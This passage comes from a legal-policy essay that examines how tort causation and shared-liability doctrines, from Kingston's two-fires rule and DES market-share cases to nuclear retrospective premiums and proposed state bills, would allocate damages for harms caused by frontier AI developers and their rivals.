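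California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), contains the same test. In the instruction, "conduct" means the culpable act or omission. If a company's only fault was to leave out a safeguard, jurors have to imagine the same release with the safeguard, not a world without the company. The victim has the burden of proof and loses if the probabilities are evenly balanced.

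Courts in several states long used a looser test, asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts has replaced it with the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

### Two fires

The but-for test gives a strange result when two wrongdoers each do enough to cause all the damage. Both would escape liability, because each could show that the other would have caused the same damage anyway.

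In *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway* (1927), sparks from the railway's locomotive started one fire, and an unknown person almost certainly started another. The fires joined 940 feet from Kingston's property and destroyed it, as either would have done alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway responsible for the entire loss. Writing for the court, Justice Owen reasoned that letting each wrongdoer use the other's wrong as a defense would allow both to escape liability at the expense of an innocent victim.

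Section 27 of the Restatement now contains a general version of this exception. Kohn (2022) explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that each act counts as a cause if it would have produced the harm "at the same time" without the others. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2017), a case about a smoker's lung cancer, a California appeals court extended the exception to three or more causes when some combination of them would have been enough to produce the harm.

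These rulings cover cases where two AI systems each do enough to cause the same disaster. Suppose agents run by two companies malfunction in the same minute, and each sends commands that would have been enough to black out a city. If both companies were careless, neither can avoid liability by arguing that the other's agent would have caused the blackout anyway. The same is true of three careless companies if any two of their agents would together have caused the blackout. In a state with several liability, each company may still pay less because the damages are divided among them.

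Owen accepted that a defendant might not be liable if the other fire had a natural cause, such as lightning, or was so much larger that it absorbed the defendant's fire. The defendant would have to prove either of these, so a developer could not avoid liability just by blaming an unidentified second system. Owen declined to follow an earlier Wisconsin decision that had cleared a railway of liability because the origin of the other fire was unknown.

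Courts and scholars disagree about whether a wrongdoer is liable when another cause, which was nobody's fault, would have produced the same harm. Kohn reads *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), the best-known Minnesota fire case, as making the wrongdoer liable whether or not the other cause was anyone's fault. She reported in 2022 that the American Law Institute was debating whether to abandon that position.

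The disagreement would matter if one of the two companies in the blackout had taken every reasonable precaution. That company's system would have a human origin, unlike lightning, but the company wouldn't have been negligent. Owen's opinion doesn't settle such a case, because it refers to negligence in some places and to human origin in others. The careless company might therefore have a better defence if its rival had been careful than if both had been careless.

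### A rival that would have come later

In a race, the usual argument is that a competitor would have released something equally dangerous a few weeks or months later. That does not fit the two-fires exception, which *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, limits to causes that are both in operation when the harm occurs. But the victim doesn't need the exception, because the ordinary test already favours them.

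The developer would have to show that the rival's system would have injured the same people. In the earlier example, even a rival certain to release an equivalent system would have had a 96 percent chance of causing no such accident. The developer's argument is stronger if both systems share a flaw that was bound to cause harm.

*Damages* (Sebok, 2024) describes how drafts of the Restatement's section on remedies would treat a situation in which the rival's disaster happens before the first case comes to trial and would have injured the same victim in the same way. It also describes how they would treat the simultaneous causes in the fire cases.

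| The other cause | At the same time | Later, but before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's wrong | Both wrongdoers are liable | The first wrongdoer still pays for the whole continuing loss |
| A natural or innocent event | The drafters take no position | The first wrongdoer pays only for losses up to the event |

Sebok, a law professor at Cardozo, gives the example of a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice causes an injury that would also have ended it. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if a disease had struck instead. Sebok cannot see why the cyclist should owe more when the second cause is malpractice than when it is a disease.

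These rules concern events that took place. A comment in the draft warns courts not to cut off damages for actual losses because of "hypothetical events that did not occur". That warning covers a rival's unreleased model, so a developer should not escape liability for a disaster by showing that a competitor might later have caused a similar one.

The case closest to a contrary authority is *Dillon v. Twin State Gas and Electric* (1932), from New Hampshire. A boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an uninsulated wire as he fell and died of the shock. The court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the electricity company had deprived him of only a moment of life, and damages should reflect that. Because the boy was already falling when he grabbed the wire, a developer could use this reasoning only if the rival's system had already put the same victims in danger they were unlikely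 to escape.

### A precaution that would have failed

A developer has a better defence if it was careless but the precaution it left out would not have prevented the harm. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles. The company offered evidence that the crash was violent enough to have broken them in any car. California's highest court held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on that theory, but let the verdict for the driver stand.

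An AI company could likewise admit that it skipped a test and argue that the test would not have revealed the flaw. If the jury agrees, a negligence claim based only on the missing test fails. This defence would work equally well for a company with no rivals.

When nobody can say what the test would have revealed, the court may have to rely on averages. In the example, testing would have cut the risk of an accident from 4 percent to 1 percent, preventing three out of four accidents. A victim could therefore argue that testing would probably have prevented this one. If testing cut the risk only to 2.5 percent, it would prevent 37.5 percent of accidents, and a victim with no other evidence would always lose. Negligence law would then give the company no reason to spend $500 million on testing, even though testing would reduce expected harm by $750 million. Strict liability would give it a reason,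 because the victim would have to show only that the system caused the harm.

Courts use similar arithmetic in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. According to the American Law Institute's draft commentary, they have generally let a claim go to the jury when exposure more than doubles the incidence of a disease. Skipping the test quadruples the risk in the first version of the AI example but raises it by only 60 percent in the second. The commentary warns against turning such thresholds into fixed rules. Courts may also be able to learn what went wrong from an AI system's records in a way they can't from medical statistics.

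A company that never ran a test can also argue that nobody knows what it would have found. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks, which would leave victims with less evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong. That would help a victim prove fault, but not necessarily that a particular precaution would have prevented the harm.

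Whether this defence works depends largely on which decision the victim challenges. If the developer is accused of failing to test the system, the court asks what would have happened with a tested one, which might have caused the same accident. The defence fails if the fault was releasing such a dangerous system at all, because the court then asks what would have happened without the release. Weil expects courts to look only at precautions, which would let developers use this defence more often than if courts were willing to judge the release itself.

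### Help from another model

The hardest case is one in which the criminal could have used another developer's model. Suppose someone uses a developer's poorly guarded model to plan an attack on a water system, and the developer shows that a competitor's model would have given the same help that same afternoon. The attack, the victims and the date would have been the same, so the victims can't rely on the differences that defeat the argument that a rival would have caused a disaster later.

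The criminal's role in the attack does not by itself protect the developer from liability. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2003), a defendant who blames a third party's later wrongdoing must prove, among other things, that it had no reason to expect such behaviour. A company that tests its models for help with cyberattacks before releasing them could hardly prove that, so it has to argue instead that the attack would have happened anyway with the other model.

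The argument is a good one under the wording of the but-for test, because the same harm would have occurred without the developer's carelessness. The two-fires exception does not seem to apply, because the competitor's model took no part in the attack. In *Melanie Mintz v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the ordinary but-for instruction in a smoking case where neither side had alleged a second independent cause. The developer can add that damages are meant to put victims where they would have been without the wrong, and that these victims would have been no better off.

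If courts accepted the defence that the harm would have happened anyway, the number of rivals could decide whether anyone was liable. Suppose a criminal whom one developer turned away would try every competing model, and each competitor's safeguards would independently stop the attempt 70 percent of the time. With one competitor, the criminal has a 30 percent chance of getting help elsewhere, so the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. With two competitors the chance rises to 51 percent, and with three to 66 percent, so the developer escapes liability. All the companies could use the same defence, and each would be safer from lawsuits because the others' safeguards were weak.

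Victims have several replies. One comes from *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), an English case about a family doctor who sent a sick child to hospital two days late. The defence argued that the hospital would have treated her badly even if she had arrived on time. Lord Neuberger, in the Court of Appeal, said that a doctor could not escape liability by proving that someone else would have been negligent. Otherwise the patient could lose her claim against the doctor because of the hospital's hypothetical negligence, and have no claim against the hospital for treatment it never had the chance to give. The victims of the water attack would be in the same position, since they can't sue a company whose model the attacker didn't use.

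*Wright* is not binding in the United States, and doctors have a closer relationship with their patients than AI developers have with strangers. But its reasoning resembles Owen's in *Kingston*, and the draft comment on hypothetical events supports the same conclusion. Neither American source settles the question, because the second fire in *Kingston* actually occurred and the draft comment is about how much a defendant owes after the victim has proved causation.

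In *Major*, Lorillard, one of the cigarette makers sued, argued that the widow had to prove her husband would have smoked safer cigarettes if Lorillard had made them. The court treated his willingness to smoke other companies' dangerous cigarettes as a question about his share of the blame, not about causation. By analogy, an attacker's willingness to try other models would count as part of the attacker's blame and would not remove the developer's. The analogy is loose because the smoker was choosing a risk to himself.

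The developer needs the defence only if providing that kind of help was careless, because otherwise the developer was not negligent. But in that case the competitor would have been careless too, so the defence relies on a wrong that the competitor never actually committed. This is less of a problem when the alternative already exists and nobody can withdraw it, as with instructions in a library book or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

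The victims therefore seem to have the better case if the attacker would otherwise have used another company's careless service. The developer seems to have the better case if the attacker could easily have found the same instructions in a book. Outcomes between those extremes are hard to predict and may depend on the attacker's chat logs, which could show whether the attacker had tried other models and whether they had refused.

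### Coal and oil from somewhere else

Fossil-fuel companies and the officials who license them have made the argument most similar to the one about AI rivals. They say that if one producer doesn't supply the fuel, customers will buy it from another, with no benefit to the climate. None of the three leading cases is about damages.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), environmental groups challenged federal coal leases that let two large Wyoming mines expand. The bureau had concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change national emissions, because power stations would get their coal elsewhere. A federal appeals court found this irrational, because removing a large supply of cheap coal would raise the price and lead some power stations to switch to other fuels. The court ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

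*Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) was an appeal over planning permission for a coal mine in New South Wales. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy coal from mines abroad. Judge Brian Preston found no certainty that they would, and added that a harmful project does not become acceptable because another, hypothetical project might do the same harm. The ruling rested on the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community as well as on climate change.

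The third case, *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, was a tort claim, but the Dutch environmental group that brought it wanted an order to cut future emissions. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its net emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell had argued that competitors would take its place. The judges doubted that competitors would replace it completely, and said that other companies' responsibilities did not remove Shell's own.

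In 2024 an appeals court overturned the order against Shell, partly because it might not have reduced emissions. The court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no basis for setting a particular percentage for one company. It also noted that Shell sells a good deal of fuel that other companies produce. Shell could comply by giving up that trade, and emissions would not fall if another company took it over.

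The distinction between reselling fuel and producing it also applies to AI. If a firm stops reselling access to another company's model, its customers can probably buy the same access from another reseller. But customers have no equivalent to buy when a frontier developer holds back a model more capable than any rival's, at least until a rival catches up.

These courts had to consider the effect of a future decision, so it mattered whether a competitor would undo that effect. A lawsuit to stop a company from releasing a model would raise the same question, and the Shell appeal suggests that such a lawsuit can fail even when the company has a duty of care. A claim for damages concerns an injury that has already happened, so the victim does not have to show that making the developer pay will reduce the world's total risk from AI.

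### What California counts as available elsewhere

Legislators can decide in advance whether a competitor's model counts as an alternative source of information. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed that year, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model" or its derivatives.

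At first, a covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by extensively retraining such a model. A developer could not have excused itself by pointing to a rival's covered model, but it might have been able to point to a smaller model, since the bill did not rule that out as a source.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, closes that gap. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as any general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and sets no minimum size. A textbook or an ordinary website therefore counts as "elsewhere", but a rival's most advanced system or a small free chatbot does not. New York's amended law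 on frontier AI uses the same wording, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

SB 53 is more generous to developers in another respect. Its exclusion does not mention an ordinary person, so information that only a specialist could find in the scientific literature may qualify. As worded, the exclusion could also cover a rival model's answer once someone has posted it on a public website, because the website is not a foundation model. But the exclusion covers only information, so a developer could not use it for a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if many other models could do the same.

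The exclusion is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which determines which risks large developers must assess and describe publicly. The law enforces these duties with civil penalties but doesn't specify how judges should decide causation when a victim sues, so a judge in the water-system case could still accept the argument about the competitor's model. The victims' lawyers could reply that California's legislature, dealing with the same kind of information, had refused to excuse one model's output because another model could provide it.

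## Court decisions: dividing damages among makers who cannot be told apart

In the water-system case, the victims know whose model the attacker used. If nobody could find that out, the victims would normally lose because they could not prove but-for causation. American courts have made a few exceptions when several companies sold the same dangerous product. Under some of these exceptions, each company pays part of the damages in every case, even when a competitor made the product. If courts applied such a rule to AI, a developer with rivals would pay less for its own carelessness, because the rivals would share the damages.

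### From two hunters to 200 drug companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in another man's direction, and a shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. California's highest court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove the shot wasn't his. If the victim had been required to prove who shot him, both hunters might have escaped liability, leaving him with nothing.

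*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980, involved many more possible defendants. Judith Sindell's mother had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for her own malignant tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. A generation later, Sindell could not find out who had made her mother's pills.

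The judges would not apply the hunters' rule unchanged, because both hunters had been in court, whereas the five companies in Sindell's appeal might all have been innocent. Instead, they created market-share liability by four votes to three. The victim has to sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company then pays a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it can prove that it did not make the pills. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

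In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California added that this liability is several, meaning each company pays only its own share. If a woman with a $1 million loss sues companies that made 70 percent of the pills, she recovers $700,000 and bears the rest herself. The court refused to scale up the companies' shares to fill the gap because it wanted each company's total payments across all cases to approximate the harm its own pills had done.

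### New York and Wisconsin

New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). *Write This Down* (Page, 2019) reports that the court divided damages by each company's share of the national market and made companies pay even if they could prove that the victim had not taken their pills. The judges wanted each company to pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole.

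Page defends national shares with an example of two drug companies and two pharmacies. Company A supplies 90 percent of the pills at the first pharmacy and 10 percent at the second, and Company B supplies the rest. Each company makes half the pills overall. The first pharmacy has kept its records, but a fire has destroyed the second's, so the court presumes equal shares there. If each pharmacy has one victim and their losses are equal, Company A pays 90 percent of the first claim and 50 percent of the second, or 70 percent of the total. With national shares, it would pay 50 percent.

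Wisconsin divides damages differently, as the Seventh Circuit's *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co* (2014) explains. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), another DES case, the state's highest court found market shares too hard to define and prove. More than 300 companies had made or sold the drug over 24 years. The court instead adopted risk-contribution liability, reasoning that each company had added to the danger. A victim can sue one company and recover the full damages from it.

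If there are several defendants, the jury divides the damages among those that cannot clear themselves. The court listed factors for the jury to consider, including market share and whether a company tested the drug, warned of its dangers, led or followed its competitors, and tried to reduce the risk. The court repeated these factors in its later opinion in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), available on FindLaw.

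*Thomas* extended the rule to white lead carbonate, a pigment in old house paint that poisons children who swallow it. Manufacturers had made it in three chemical forms, but the majority thought this did not matter because lead did the damage in all of them. The companies also complained that the paint could date from any time between 1900 and 1978, which made it almost impossible to prove their innocence. The majority answered that the companies were asking to be excused because "they got away with it for too long". In a dissent quoted by National Review, a judge objected that companies could owe damages "for a product they may or may not have produced".

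The *Thomas* jury did not have to divide the damages, because it found that Thomas had not proved that the pigment injured him. In 2011 Wisconsin's legislature barred the risk-contribution rule in lead-paint cases, according to Hamilton Consulting, and it later tried to apply the ban to lawsuits already under way. In *Gibson*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the state constitution protected those lawsuits and that the rule did not violate federal due process. Ernest Gibson's house was built in 1919, and DuPont made the pigment until 1924, so the five-year overlap could be enough to make DuPont pay under the rule.

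Lawyers filed about 170 lawsuits on this theory, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021). Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment against three companies. The Seventh Circuit reversed the judgment in 2021, ruling in favour of one company and ordering a new trial for the other two.

### Products that differ

Most courts have been unwilling to extend these rules beyond DES. Page describes several refusals in New York. An appeals court rejected market-share liability for lead paint in 1999 because paint makers had used different amounts of lead. Other judges rejected it for cigarettes, because smokers know which brands they smoked, and for breast implants, because their designs and warnings differed.

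New York's highest court also refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Shooting victims accused manufacturers of careless marketing that fed the illegal gun trade. The judges noted that guns are not identical and that investigators can often identify the maker. More importantly, the companies had marketed their guns differently, so they might have contributed to the illegal trade to degrees that their sales would not reflect.

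Page found one exception to the requirement of identical products. In 1991 Hawaii's highest court allowed market-share liability in the case of a man who had caught HIV from a blood-clotting protein. The protein was dangerous only if the donor had the virus, so only some batches were harmful. Page criticises the court for not explaining why it dropped the requirement. The case does resemble frontier AI more than the DES cases do in one respect, because only four companies could have supplied the protein and the man sued all of them.

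### When nobody can name the model

DES makers sold to wholesalers and kept no records of who took their pills. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, and its logs can show who asked for what and when. The people suing OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT therefore don't need market-share liability.

The developer is harder to identify when the victim never deals with the model directly, as when a criminal uses it to write a fraudulent email. The developer may also have deleted its logs by the time the injury is discovered. If the criminal ran a downloaded or stolen copy on a private computer, the developer never had any logs of that use. Investigators who seize the computer could still compare the model file on it with known models.

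*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If such thefts had to be reported, investigators would at least know which models a criminal might have.

Suppose models from two companies jointly run a chemical plant, one of them issues a command that causes an explosion, and the operator kept no record of which model issued it. If both companies were careless, the case is closer to *Summers* than to *Sindell*, because the victims can sue everyone who could have caused the harm. Each company would then owe the whole amount unless it could prove that its model did not issue the command. A victim might even try suing every frontier developer on this basis, since there are only a few, but would have to prove that each had been careless towards the victim, as both hunters in *Summers* had been.

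A rule that lets companies clear themselves rewards careful developers for keeping logs. Suppose two developers would otherwise split the damages equally, but one is careful enough that it expects to be the cause in only one case out of five. Without logs, it pays half the damages. With logs that show who caused the harm, it pays everything in one case and nothing in the other four, an average of a fifth. The careless developer would prefer to have no logs, but its rival's logs will expose it anyway. New York's rule removes this reward, because a company still has to pay even if it proves that it did not cause the harm.

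### Are frontier models identical products?

The *Thomas* judges distinguished three ways products can be interchangeable. They can do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk. Many frontier models do the same job, since a criminal could use any of several to write a fraudulent email. The emails might also look the same to the victim, even if a specialist could tell them apart.

However, frontier models don't all carry the same risk, because developers test them differently and give them different safeguards. The victim's complaint will often be that one developer's safeguards were inadequate. The same problem defeated the claims against gun makers.

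The toxicologist in *Thomas* testified that differences between the lead pigments did not change what the lead did to the body, whereas differences between AI safeguards can determine whether a criminal gets any help at all. Victims would therefore have a weak comparison if they replied that the pigments also differed and that all frontier models share a dangerous ability, such as writing malicious code.

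The requirement fits best when several companies offer copies of the same downloadable model. In that case everyone knows who trained the model but not which company ran it. Even those companies may add different filters.

### Paying for 40 percent of everyone's accidents

Market-share liability worked reasonably well for DES because the pills were identical and there were thousands of victims. Suppose 10,000 women each lost $1 million, and one company had sold 40 percent of the pills. Its pills probably injured about 4,000 of the women, who together lost $4 billion. If the company pays 40 percent of every claim, it also pays $4 billion. The rule gives the company the right incentive to sell less of a dangerous drug, since each pill it sells raises its damages by as much as the expected harm from that pill.

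The rule gives a company too little reason to make its own product safer. Suppose a frontier developer can spend $600 million on a precaution that cuts the expected harm from its model by $1 billion. If it has to pay for the harm its own model does, it takes the precaution and comes out $400 million ahead. If it pays a fixed 40 percent of the whole industry's damages, it doesn't take the precaution, which would save it only $400 million and save its rivals the other $600 million. At that share, the developer will pay for a precaution only if it prevents at least $2.50 of harm for every dollar it costs. This calculation leaves out any prize for finishing first.

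In the DES litigation, the errors from dividing damages by market share roughly cancelled out over thousands of cases, but after a single AI catastrophe there may be no later cases to offset them. Suppose one of three developers causes a $50 billion disaster, nobody can tell which, and they have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the market. The largest would pay $20 billion, which is $30 billion too little if its model was responsible and $20 billion too much if it was not.

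The shares might still be right on average if each developer's chance of causing a disaster were proportional to its sales. There is little reason to expect that, since a small developer with poor safeguards could be the most dangerous of the three, and a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test might have no sales.

### Shares based on risk

Dividing damages by risk, as Wisconsin does, could restore the lost incentive. Suppose the industry's expected damages are $4 billion and the developer's model accounts for $1.6 billion of that, so the developer's share is 40 percent. The precaution lowers the expected harm from its model to $600 million and the industry's total to $3 billion, so its share should fall to 20 percent. The developer would then expect to pay $600 million instead of $1.6 billion, saving the full $1 billion.

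This depends on the court noticing the improvement. If the court credits the developer with only a quarter of it, the share falls to 36 percent, and the developer expects to pay $1.08 billion. The table compares the rules for a precaution that costs $600 million.

| What the developer pays | Saving from the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for its own model | $1 billion | Yes |
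| A fixed 40 percent of industry damages | $400 million | No |
| A share based on risk, measured accurately | $1 billion | Yes |
| A share based on risk, with a quarter of the improvement counted | $520 million | No |
| All industry damages, because its rivals cannot pay | $1 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, the court has to recognise at least two fifths of the improvement before the developer will pay for it.

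The last row shows an odd effect of joint and several liability. If the developer's rivals are bankrupt, it has to pay for everyone's accidents, so it gains the full benefit of making its own model safer. But it would still owe an expected $3 billion, of which its own model accounts for only $600 million. That would give a careful company a strong reason to leave the market to careless rivals.

Risk would be difficult to measure because the factors in *Collins* describe how a company behaved, and a jury would have to turn them into percentages without any record of past catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many AI developers for revealing too little about their safety measures, testing and governance. Ramakrishnan points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Much of the evidence about a developer's share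 would therefore come from the developer, which would pay less if its model looked safe.

An independent evaluator with access to each company's models and records could estimate the shares. A developer deciding whether to spend $600 million on safeguards needs to know beforehand that the court will count the spending. A jury sets the shares only after the disaster, when everyone knows which precautions would have mattered. A regulator could announce each company's share in advance and revise it when the company improves its safeguards.

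### Proposals to apply market-share liability to AI

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI when victims cannot tell which company harmed them. A few very large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some injuries may not appear for years. Lior's examples are AI-assisted gene editing and harms from facial recognition. Lior also sees a moral reason for companies to share the cost, since they learn from each other's experience and follow similar safety standards.

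The argument from delay is the strongest of these, because logs may have disappeared by the time a victim falls ill. With so few companies in the industry, it is easier to find enough of them to sue, but also easier to work out which one was responsible. Models built by similar methods can still differ a good deal in how well they resist misuse.

Lior also expects the threat of market-share liability to make companies document and track their products. Page similarly notes that manufacturers in general can avoid the rule by keeping better records or making their products easy to recognise. This may be the best argument for using the rule in AI. It would do the most good if it led companies to keep logs, so that courts rarely had to apply it.

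Lior cites a proposal to require all makers of a given type of self-driving car to share the cost of unavoidable accidents involving that type. Sharing costs weakens incentives less in these cases, because by definition no maker could have prevented the accidents. It could still weaken the incentive to find new ways of preventing them.

Lior proposes joint and several liability for AI agents that several people or companies control together. Everyone who would have to pay had some control over the agent, unlike a competitor with a similar model.

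### The Future of Life Institute's bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published two model bills for American states. Both apply joint and several liability only to companies connected with the model that caused the harm, so rivals that had built a separate model would not share the damages.

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for the worst accidents. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Liability would fall on the frontier developers in the model's "chain of development", which includes whoever trained the original model, substantially improved it or released its weights. Each developer's final share would depend on how much it had contributed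 to the harm.

A developer that built the model alone would owe all the damages, however many rivals it had. In the example, it would save the full $1 billion by taking the precaution, so it would take it. If two developers had built the model in succession and expected to split the damages 40 to 60, the one with the smaller share would save only $400 million. But unlike rivals, these companies will often have a contract with each other, so they could agree to share the cost of a precaution that benefits both. Dividing the damages according to each company's part in the harm would also reduce the problem.

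The chain can include a company that never agreed to be part of it. Tsalidis counts the developer of any model from which another company derived its own, including by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. If a competitor distilled a model, removed its safeguards and caused a catastrophe, the original developer might owe the full damages, and would be left with them if the competitor could not pay. Such a rival would increase the developer's expected liability. The developer could avoid liability if its contribution was too remote from the harm, but the bill does not specify whether copying without permission would make it too remote.

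A special rule in the bill makes a developer that releases its weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Theft of the weights is not a release, but the company that trained the stolen model still seems to belong to the chain. If it does, strict liability would give it a reason to invest in security.

This bill would exempt companies that only use, resell or build products on a frontier model, though other laws would still apply to them. It would also void contracts that require these companies to cover a frontier developer's damages. The developer could not make its customers pay the damages it owed, but it could still charge them more in advance, as in Tsoy's model.

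The second bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), courts are unsure whether AI models count as products under existing liability law. The bill would declare that they do. The victim would have to show that the model was defective. Developers, distributors and companies using the model could then each owe the full damages if their own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm.

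When dividing the damages among these companies, courts would consider how much each contributed to the defect and what each knew about the model's risks. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else's change to the model caused the harm and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that change. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count as such a change.

Neither bill specifies who pays when nobody can identify the model that caused the harm. The strict liability bill allows claims only against developers in that model's chain, so a victim who could not name the model would have to rely on existing law, including any market-share rule a court was willing to apply. The threshold could also be a problem, because when deaths or injuries build up over a year, the bill counts only those from a single developer's models. If two developers' models each caused 60 deaths in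 separate incidents, neither developer would reach the threshold of 100.

The product liability bill would make identification easier by requiring developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume that its safeguards and testing were inadequate. But the court could use that assumption only to decide whether the model was defective, not whether it was the one involved.

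## Existing pools: industries in which firms pay for each other's disasters

Market-share liability makes rivals divide the damages when nobody can tell which of them caused the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that frontier developers also divide damages when the responsible company is known but can't pay. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurance company fails. Nuclear operators and shipowners have related arrangements, so there is some experience of how companies behave when they have to pay for each other's disasters.

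### Friedman's proposal

The responsible developer would pay first. If a catastrophe cost more than it could afford, all the other frontier developers would cover the excess through a shared pool. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The US agency that insures bank deposits uses a similar formula to charge banks. If developers could buy catastrophe insurance, the pool would pay only after the insurance ran out. Victims would still have to win their case against the responsible developer, so Friedman accepts that the pool would achieve little if courts rarely found developers liable.

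Friedman intends the pool to slow the race as well as to pay victims. He illustrates the problem by quoting Elon Musk, who held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not". In a pool, Musk's company would owe money for its rivals' failures, so it would have a reason to watch them. Developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or insure one another, as many large American law firms do. They would also have a reason to share tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour, which are hard to profit from because rivals can copy them.

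One objection to such a pool is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the other companies should pay nothing until the responsible company has paid all it can. That company then has as much to lose as it does under ordinary tort law, where the victims bear whatever it can't pay. Friedman also argues that developers who suspect the pool is making their rivals reckless will watch those rivals more closely.

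Friedman isn't sure exhaustion is the best trigger, though. A developer's collapse might interrupt valuable safety research or let a less scrupulous buyer, perhaps a foreign one, acquire its staff and technology. The pool could instead start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the company can afford, or when a public authority decides it should. Exhaustion could also remain the rule, with exceptions. To limit moral hazard under these alternatives, Friedman suggests treating the pool's payments as loans and restricting the company's access to government grants and legal safe harbours.

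Leaving the decision to an authority looks like the worst of these options in a race, because the developer closest to winning could argue most convincingly that it was too valuable to lose. The pool would then protect the company with the strongest reason to hurry.

### Nuclear operators as each other's insurers

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of a commercial nuclear reactor liable for the harm an accident does to the public, up to a limit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These "retrospective premiums" would raise about $15 billion.

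The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that a 5 percent surcharge would bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full premium would take over six years. The industry owes nothing above the limit, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

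Nobody has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers only about $71 million. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666* includes a statement that raises the question of how to make sure operators could pay, since most of the money is due only after an accident.

The premiums give an operator little reason to make its own plant safer. Shares are equal, so a company with one reactor would pay about 1 percent of the second layer whether the accident happened at its own plant or at somebody else's. An operator still has a reason to prevent accidents, because it could lose a valuable reactor, but the liability rule adds little to that incentive. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) therefore goes too far when it concludes that operators have no incentive to consider the financial cost of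 hazards particular to their own plants.

American operators nevertheless monitor each other closely. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded nine months after Three Mile Island. By 2010 it had carried out more than 1,200 plant reviews. At a closed annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives a ranking of their companies. One executive called this practice "management by embarrassment". INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry, but it wrote them too tactfully to be much use. It wrote more frankly once only the plant's owner received them.

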